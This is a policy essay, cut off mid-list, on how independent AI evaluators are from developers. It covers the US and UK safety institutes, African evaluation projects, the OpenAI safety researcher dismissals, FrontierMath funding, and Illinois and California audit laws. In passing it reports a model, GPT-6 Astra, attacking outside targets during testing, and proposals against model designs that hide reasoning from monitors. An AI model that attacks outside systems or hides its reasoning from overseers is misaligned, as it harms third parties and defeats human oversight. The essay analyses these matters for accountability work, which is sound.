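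Burns's successor resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

No developer seems to have caused this. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's role and increasing its funding, perhaps partly out of self-interest, since a small civilian centre that can't delay a release may suit a developer better than security officials who might. The halt covers both favourable and unfavourable assessments, so it doesn't show that anyone wanted to suppress a particular finding. But an evaluator that needs its funder's approval to publish isn't independent, whatever the funder's reasons.

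Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre prominence and money. They have a point, because its tests seem to have had little influence when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A law might give the centre a more stable position, since it would be harder to abolish, but the law would protect publication only if it included a provision for that. One bill would establish the centre in statute with $20 million a year, although the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million.

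A public evaluator that is short of money is also more likely to rely on private suppliers. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta had bought a 49% stake in Scale the year before. Nothing suggests that the benchmark favours Meta's models, but a better-funded centre could have written its own.

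### An unwelcome result from the British institute

GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in the British institute's test but not in OpenAI's own, so a public body can report a result that a developer would rather not see. But OpenAI had given the institute all its pre-release access voluntarily. The result is therefore evidence about what the institute will report once it has access, but little evidence about whether a developer expecting a much worse result would have given it access.

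There are other cases like Astra. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from the US centre. The US centre may have passed on its findings privately, particularly if they were classified. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues for a stronger US centre, but readers can check its claim against the developers' reports. Those reports can't show how many unwelcome findings the developers left out.

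The British institute's independence also has weak points. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute's findings a route to him but brings it close to a government with its own hopes for the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the research fund it runs. The institute also lacks statutory regulatory powers, so a future minister could probably narrow its work easily. The EU AI Office is better protected against this because changing its legal powers would require new legislation, although the Commission could still choose not to use them.

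### Who designs a test and who can run it

Public evaluators also depend on one another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

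Both belong to Power, the first part of the PAAI framework (Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence). Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets resources, such as how long it can use them. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the setting it is meant to inform. Independence requires that an evaluator be free to choose its targets and publish, and that it be able to repeat its tests and continue its work without a provider's approval.

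Adan and colleagues applied the framework to African projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources in research databases, policy reports and code repositories, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions or users, and have enough public documentation to answer at least two of the framework's four questions. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

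Crossing the two kinds of authority gives four configurations:

| | Evaluator controls at least some infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure, or the project uses none |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator leads the design | Constrained independence (3 projects) | Dependent innovation (5 projects) |
| Others lead the design | Execution without design (no African project) | Extractive collaboration (4 projects) |

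A Spanish study of fetal ultrasound is an example of extractive collaboration. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and ten African co-authors received credit for collecting images, but researchers in Spain designed the study and did all the analysis. The computing ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so a need for expensive hardware did not keep the hospitals out of that work.

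Masakhane, an African research community, designed Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, but depended on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models. The team tested the models through the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. It published independently, but either company could have ended the team's access.

Projects that led their own design but used infrastructure controlled by others were at most partially independent. Only two projects were highly independent, and both controlled their design and infrastructure. In one, Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. In the other, a group of South African universities built a collection of labelled tweets with its own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

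### Kenya's institute in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues then checked whether this pattern was unique to Africa. They coded the roles of all ten member institutes in the three joint exercises that the international network had published: a pilot in November 2024, tests of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and tests of AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the last one, which leaves 29 records. Seven are blank because the pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it.

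Of the other 22 records, eight are for institutes that led all or part of an exercise, and all eight ran models. Only five of the remaining 14 did. One of these five is for the EU AI Office, which has the strongest legal powers of the institutes but ran cybersecurity tests in July 2025 that others had designed. As far as the reports show, Canada didn't run a model in any of the exercises, so national wealth doesn't fully explain who did.

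Kenya, the only African member, has no record of running a model either. In the February exercise, Singapore's institute ran two models in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for judging the answers. Kenyan staff labelled the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July they built ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents would use, but Singapore ran the tasks on its platform and scored them by Singapore's methods. France was the only other institute outside the leaders to contribute new tasks. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to the design, Kenya is the only one with no record of running models.

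Control of the scoring mattered because the scoring was unreliable. AI models judged the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judging model. In most risk categories the disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part in the testing.

Errors on this scale can hide large differences between models. Suppose a judge mislabels 20% of good runs as bad and 20% of bad runs as good. A model that misbehaves in 5% of runs will appear to do so in 23% (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), and one that misbehaves in 15% will appear to do so in 29%. The second model misbehaves three times as often as the first but appears to do so only about a quarter more often. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice such mistakes in Kiswahili, but nothing in the reports indicates that they had the right to change the judge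 and rerun the test.

Evaluators in more countries would also choose different things to test. Kenya's fraud tasks brought regional risks into the July exercise. In February, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, which an English test could not have revealed. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead the testing for at least one category of harm, including the scoring, have direct access to models and computing power, and be free to reuse the tests afterwards.

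Language tests need not cost much. Sunbird's study took about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors. Tests of hacking ability cost more, if the British institute is right, so small institutes will probably have to share equipment for them.

### Problems with the framework

Adan and colleagues concede that their main finding, the link between infrastructure and independence, is partly built into their definitions. They argue that the cases still add something, because design authority alone never raised independence above partial. But their coding rules made that result almost inevitable. They define partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, which describes nearly any project that designs its own tests and borrows the means to run them. It is more informative that only two of the ten African projects that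 ran evaluations had authority over both design and infrastructure.

The joint exercises also show more about relations between governments than about developers. The pilot and the February language tests used models that anyone can download, so Kenya didn't need a company's permission to use them. Kenya may have lacked the computing power, or the institutes may have agreed to divide the work. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from published documents which explanation is right, and that an institute may have had a role that went unreported.

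Documents are even worse at recording informal influence. In the 2024 pilot, the US centre counts as a leader that ran its own models. A reader could not have predicted from that record that officials would stop the centre's publications in 2026, which the public learned from anonymous sources. Adan and colleagues plan interviews, which could uncover some of this influence if people trust the interviewers.

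The framework's most questionable choice is how it treats grants. It counts philanthropic grants as fully under the evaluator's control, but usually counts computing power lent by a company as only partly so, because the company can take it back. This is reasonable for a single project, since a foundation rarely withdraws a grant halfway through and usually has no model of its own to protect. But Adan and colleagues also count the ability to keep operating over time as part of independence, and an evaluator whose donor doesn't renew will have to stop.

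If the rules treated grants like company credits, Sunbird would drop from high to partial independence. The South African universities' project would then be the only one of the twelve with high independence, and it relied on volunteers and had no dedicated funding. The change would also matter a great deal for AI safety, where one donor provides most of the funding that doesn't come from the companies. Under the present rules, a nonprofit evaluator that refuses all payment from developers would count as controlling its own resources, even if a single foundation could close it by not renewing its grant.

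## Case reports: dissent inside companies, undisclosed funding and a shared contractor

Informal influence rarely shows up in official documents, but it sometimes comes to light when a dispute becomes public. A single case can show that a company has fired someone for talking to an outside evaluator, but not how often this happens. Three dismissals would get the same press coverage whether the company had five critics on its staff or five hundred, and a company that frightened all its critics into silence would get none. The best-documented disputes also involve well-known people at large developers, because journalists follow them, so they may be a poor guide to what happens to a junior researcher at a small nonprofit.

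### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had earlier helped found Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at UK AISI.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal for developers to agree not to build them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.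 He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt because METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. They communicated through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, a private messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about the scope of METR's work. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR wouldn't get enough access.

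On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

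OpenAI says the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), adds that the inquiry found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described, and that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

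Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, deny leaking anything to The Information. They say that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being the source. All three researchers say that they never received a written explanation. The reasons they report hearing differ:

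| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still changing | Signal wasn't approved for this, but its use wasn't the only reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The same as for Korbak |
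| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI's comment on Wang makes her dismissal harder to understand. If her access was not the problem, the company must have objected to something she did with that access or to something else. She says she didn't share what she had read.

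### Retaliation or enforcement?

Much of the public record fits either explanation. A company looking for a leak would naturally check the phones of staff who talked to the suspected leaker, and a company that wanted to be rid of its critics would find a leak inquiry convenient. OpenAI's vagueness in public is weak evidence, because employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. Its silence towards the researchers, if they describe it correctly, is harder to defend, because an employer can keep its reasons from the press and still give them in writing to the person it is firing.

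OpenAI did have reason to worry about leaks. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that in August, before the leak, a senior executive moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work. On October 13, prosecutors announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Nothing links that case to the three researchers.

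An earlier case makes some observers more suspicious. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, though it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says the company had earlier given him an official warning for sending its board a memo about security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. At least in his case, OpenAI told him which action it had fired him for.

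A third explanation is possible, in which a company enforces a genuine rule but punishes mostly its critics. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees have discussed work on an unapproved app. Investigators looking for a leak to a safety group check only the 20 people who deal with such groups, and find that 6 of them have broken the rule. The company fires those 6, all of whom work on safety, while the other 294 offenders keep their jobs. Nobody meant to retaliate, but the remaining staff will conclude that talking to safety groups is risky.

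Several kinds of evidence could narrow this down:

- **The rules in force in August.** OpenAI calls its policies clear. The researchers say that the company was developing them as the investigation went along.
- **The treatment of comparable staff.** The inquiry covered more people than the three. If others had used Signal in the same way but had not campaigned on safety, and they kept their jobs, that would point to retaliation.
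- **The messages.** A message that revealed a confidential design would support OpenAI, even if it had nothing to do with the leak to The Information. Unfortunately, the disappearing messages may have taken the best evidence for either side with them.
- **The discussions that led to the decision.** These would show who proposed the dismissals and whether anyone mentioned the researchers' campaigning.

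Outsiders would probably see the messages and internal discussions only if a court or a legislature demanded them. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on October 29, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They asked for answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply. The three researchers do not seem to have sued by early December.

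A company can also overrule dissenting employees without punishing them. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the four evaluators with which OpenAI signed agreements in November, though the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Evaluators also continued to speak out after the dismissals. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of withholding promised access while Apollo was still working there, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's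 research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the plans.

The effect on OpenAI's staff is harder to judge. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but the claim is plausible whatever OpenAI's motive was, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid it. Their letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. As Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI would say so whether or not it meant it, so clear written rules would be much better evidence that it did.

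### A rejected paper at Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, lost her job in December 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru replied that she would take her name off if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Google said it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

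Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored too much relevant work and that its authors had given the company a day to review it instead of the required two weeks. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google often approved papers with less than two weeks' notice. As in the OpenAI case, the question is whether the company enforced a real rule more strictly against a critic. Only Google has the records of other papers that could settle this.

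The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers. Gebru later founded a research institute with grants from several foundations. She could keep working because people outside the industry were willing to fund her and because she was already famous. A less prominent researcher who received the same instruction might have withdrawn the paper without anyone outside Google knowing.

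Internal review can also discourage research without an open dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of AI. OpenAI did not respond. His account concerns papers that would not appear in publication records, but it comes from a single former employee.

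### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth more than everything else they owned. Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

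Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and told most former employees that it would not hold them to those terms.

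This evidence is unusually strong because the contracts themselves threatened a penalty for criticism, so nobody had to guess at a motive. It also shows that counting public critics can be misleading. Before May 2024, anyone who judged opinion among former OpenAI employees by their public statements would have missed the views of those who had signed. Because the agreement's effect was hidden, the same could be true of other companies whose exit papers have not leaked.

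It is harder to say how much criticism the agreements prevented. Some people who signed would have stayed quiet anyway, out of loyalty or because they had nothing critical to say. In June 2024, soon after OpenAI gave up the terms, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns in public when internal channels fail. The timing suggests that being released from the terms encouraged some of them to speak, but by then the news had drawn so much attention to OpenAI that a letter might have appeared even without the release.

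### Subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI has also put pressure on outside critics. In 2025, while defending against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, several of which had opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for an AI safety law in California, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and its former employees.

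Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode denied that Musk funded it. OpenAI's question was fair, since a rival who secretly paid for criticism would be concealing a conflict of interest, which is what critics accuse developers of doing. But Kwon's explanation justifies the requests about Musk much better than the requests about a state law. A narrower subpoena would have settled the question about funding and burdened the nonprofits less.

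A subpoena can discourage criticism even if it fails. A group with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer and search its files, and people who wrote to it in confidence learn that OpenAI may read their messages. No one can tell from the public cases how many groups decided that criticising OpenAI wasn't worth the trouble. The subpoenas also drew open criticism inside the company. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that they didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so, but he stayed at OpenAI.

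### Dissent that got through

The largest act of dissent so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI firms called for an international effort to slow AI development until safety research could keep up. Wang later counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. According to the fired researchers' letter, 394 signatures came from OpenAI.

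Signing was clearly not enough to get someone fired, since OpenAI could hardly have dismissed 394 people. That safety in numbers may have brought out opinions that few would have voiced alone. Of the other 90%, some presumably disagreed with the letter, some may have been afraid to sign and others probably never read it. An anonymous vote on the same text would help to separate these groups.

The fired researchers' work also influenced people outside OpenAI. Korbak had helped METR produce its report on the Hugging Face attack, and the report shook Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic. Coxon resigned publicly days later, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Amodei and Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing. Other events were pushing them the same way, so their endorsement can't be credited to one resignation, but the ideas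 of dissenting employees had reached the heads of the two companies within about two months.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also resigned that autumn. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team (a group working on how to control AI systems smarter than people), resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. The company closed the team the same week. The publication Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. Each departure gave the public a critic who could speak more freely, but it also removed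 someone who knew OpenAI's plans from the company's internal debates.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff who object, and sometimes quit, have achieved a lot for their effort, partly because companies fear losing people they can't easily replace. This is probably true of senior researchers with several job offers, but much less true of a new employee whose visa depends on the job. Any list of successes will also leave out objections that managers ignored and nobody outside the company heard about.

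The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* claims that safety groups rarely criticise Anthropic for fear of losing funding or jobs, but offers no data. It also describes Anthropic's leadership as "roughly" the field's only funder, whereas in grant records most of the money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. The claim about future funding is more plausible, given the size of the Anthropic founders' pledges. Yet the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, more than 1,000 people signed the Center's *MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused the company of racing towards superintelligence and weakening its safety commitments. Many people were therefore willing to criticise Anthropic at a sensitive moment, though those who expected grants or jobs from it may have been the least likely to sign.

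### Who paid for FrontierMath

A funder can also influence research by keeping its role secret. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. At the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only in January 2025, after a contractor complained online.

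Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted this was a mistake. He said Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. To check OpenAI's results, Epoch was setting aside some problems whose solutions it would not give the company.

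Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But without disclosure, mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI could not make that choice, and readers of the o3 announcement could not take into account that the company had paid for the test. Epoch's integrity could not replace disclosure, because outsiders could not know that they needed to rely on it.

The problems that Epoch set aside were a sensible but limited safeguard, because Epoch planned for only 50. A model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on a set of 50 by luck. A fall from 25% to 5% would therefore be strong evidence that the model had benefited from seeing the other problems, but a fall to 18% would be very weak evidence. In April 2025 Epoch measured the public version of o3 at about 10%, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had announced and used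 less computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's original score was improper.

The FrontierMath contract is a reason to ask about secrecy clauses even when a funder has no say over results. Epoch and its mathematicians chose the problems, and Epoch could publish the benchmark, but it could not say who had paid. A rule that lets funders stay anonymous for some months would also hide the funder from people who read the results when they are new, and they are the readers who matter most.

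### One contractor, several developers

Competing developers may depend on the same outside firm. In 2026, Meta and Google each had an incident during model tests run by Irregular, a security company. It is not clear whether Irregular also ran the tests behind Anthropic's incidents that year. Anthropic's incidents would be further evidence of a shared weakness only if Irregular ran those tests, since a developer can also make mistakes in its own test setup. Developers could remove this kind of doubt by naming the contractor in every incident report.

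Sharing a contractor can make failures less frequent but more widespread, without changing the average number of developers affected. Suppose four developers each hire a different contractor, and each contractor independently has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in a given year. The chance that at least one developer is affected is 19% (1 − 0.95⁴), and the chance that two or more are affected is 1.4%. If all four use the same contractor, and any mistake reaches all of them, there is a 5% chance that all four are affected and a 95% chance that none are. The average is 0.2 developers affected per year in both cases.

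A shared contractor gains experience faster than four small ones would, and once it has fixed a fault for one client, it can fix it for the others. This only works if it is free to tell the others what went wrong, which a confidentiality agreement with the first client might prevent.

Meta's and Google's incidents were at least discovered. A contractor's mistake could also make models look safer than they are, for example by causing a scoring program to count dangerous behaviour as harmless. Several developers would then publish reassuring results that seemed to confirm one another, and no incident would alert anyone to the error. Someone would have to repeat the test with a different contractor's tools to catch it. A list of independent evaluators is therefore much less reassuring if most of them bought their tools from the same firm.

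## Rules on who chooses, pays and accredits evaluators

A law could require developers to admit auditors and to publish unfavourable reports. So far, both have depended mostly on developers' consent. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, and California set up a system for approving auditors. Neither state stops a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor.

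### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later. The audit requirement in the Act applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

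Each developer hires its own auditor. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety, but no agency licenses it. The developer may pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditing firm that owns shares in the developer plainly has one, but it's less clear whether Accenture's business of promoting Anthropic's tools counts. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff, but the Act doesn't expressly bar people who own shares in the developer from the audit team.

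In an Illinois audit, the auditor judges whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following a safety framework that the company writes itself. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as dangerous capabilities and the security of the model's files, but the company sets the thresholds. If one company promises extra safeguards for any model that could help a biology student make a pathogen, and another promises them only for a model that could help an expert, the first could fail its audit and the second could pass, even with identical models and safeguards. The audit will therefore be better evidence that a company follows its framework than that the framework is adequate.

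The auditor has a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. That is more than most evaluators can get by contract. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. The Act names no body that could quickly settle a dispute over what is necessary.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company decides what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons allow. The state's attorney general can request the report, but receives it with the same redactions. A company could therefore hide evidence of a breach from the official who would have to prove it, at least until a lawsuit forced the company to produce the full version.

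A bad finding doesn't stop a release. The Illinois General Assembly let only the attorney general seek penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that breaks its own safety framework commits a violation, so a critical audit could lead to a case. But at its 2025 rate of revenue, Anthropic would take in $3 million in less than six hours, so bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than the penalty.

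### California approves auditors without requiring audits

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a status called independent verification organisation (IVO) for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for granting the status and procedures for withdrawing it by January 1, 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO depends on that company for its operations or management.

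The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but not conclusive. Under an early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. That would have given developers strong reasons both to seek audits and to look for a lenient certifier. The final law weakens both incentives.

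AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from examining a company in which they had a financial interest (California Legislature) or one that had employed them in the previous 12 months (LegiList, *AB 1405*). The California Senate Judiciary Committee described exceptions to auditors' duty of confidentiality for official inquiries and for quality review by other professionals. Without such exceptions, nobody could check an auditor's work against the original evidence. MLex (2026) expects California to follow these laws with audit requirements.

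### The European Code, the White House Accord and the federal bill

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the developer runs the search, and if it offers too little time or access, evaluators may decline and leave it free to proceed without one.

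The White House Accord of September 2026 is even less specific, because it doesn't set out how outside evaluation should work. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) regard the Accord as an endorsement of self-regulation that could devalue independent verification.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest developers to have IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department assess them every six months. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and Congress had not passed it by October. If it became law, Illinois could accept the federal audits in place of its own, provided they were at least as strict. A separate discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That protection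 would make it easier for small nonprofits to enter the field, but it would also give IVOs one less reason to work carefully.

In the table, a dash means that the detail is unclear.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord | FRONTIER AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Signed September 2026, IVO criteria due by 2028 and registration by 2029 | Open to signatories since 2025 | Signed September 2026 | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
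| Duty to have an outside evaluation | Yes, yearly | No | For signatories, with exceptions | Voluntary promise | Yes, every six months |
| Who selects the evaluator | Developer | Whoever hires the auditor | Developer | Not specified | – |
| Who pays | Developer may pay | Assessed company may pay | – | Not specified | – |
| Who accredits | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Not specified | Commerce Department |
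| Conflicts barred | Financial interests, fees that depend on the result | Fees that depend on the result; agency also weighs dependence on the company | Evaluator must be independent | Not specified | – |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | IVOs report yearly on their methods and funding, not on audit results | Results go to the EU AI Office | Not specified | – |
| After a bad finding | Attorney general can seek penalties for the breach | Audit can serve as evidence in a lawsuit | Developer weighs it, and the Commission can enforce the AI Act | No legal penalty | – |

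### Three designs for stronger evaluation

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. No law requires developers to follow AEF-1, so its effect depends on evaluators jointly refusing weaker terms. A shared minimum makes it harder for a developer to get weaker terms by making evaluators compete, though it can still hire one that has not adopted the standard. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum, and colleagues would also bar people from an evaluation if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company. The Illinois Act only requires auditors to disclose such conflicts.

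Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine a whole company, including its security and its internal use of models. They define four assurance levels, which tell readers how far a conclusion depends on trusting the company:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
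- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Such a scale would let a reader distinguish a review of documents that the company had selected from an examination of the company's own records, even if both ended in a pass. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a yearly audit of one model could be five releases out of date before the next audit.

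To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company but don't make adopting one a condition of auditing. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. Their organisations could gain work or influence from a growing audit system, but these staff are also among the people who know best what developers withhold.

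Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from the company altogether. Their system would work in five steps:

1. An oversight body decides which IVOs qualify, and for what kinds of work.
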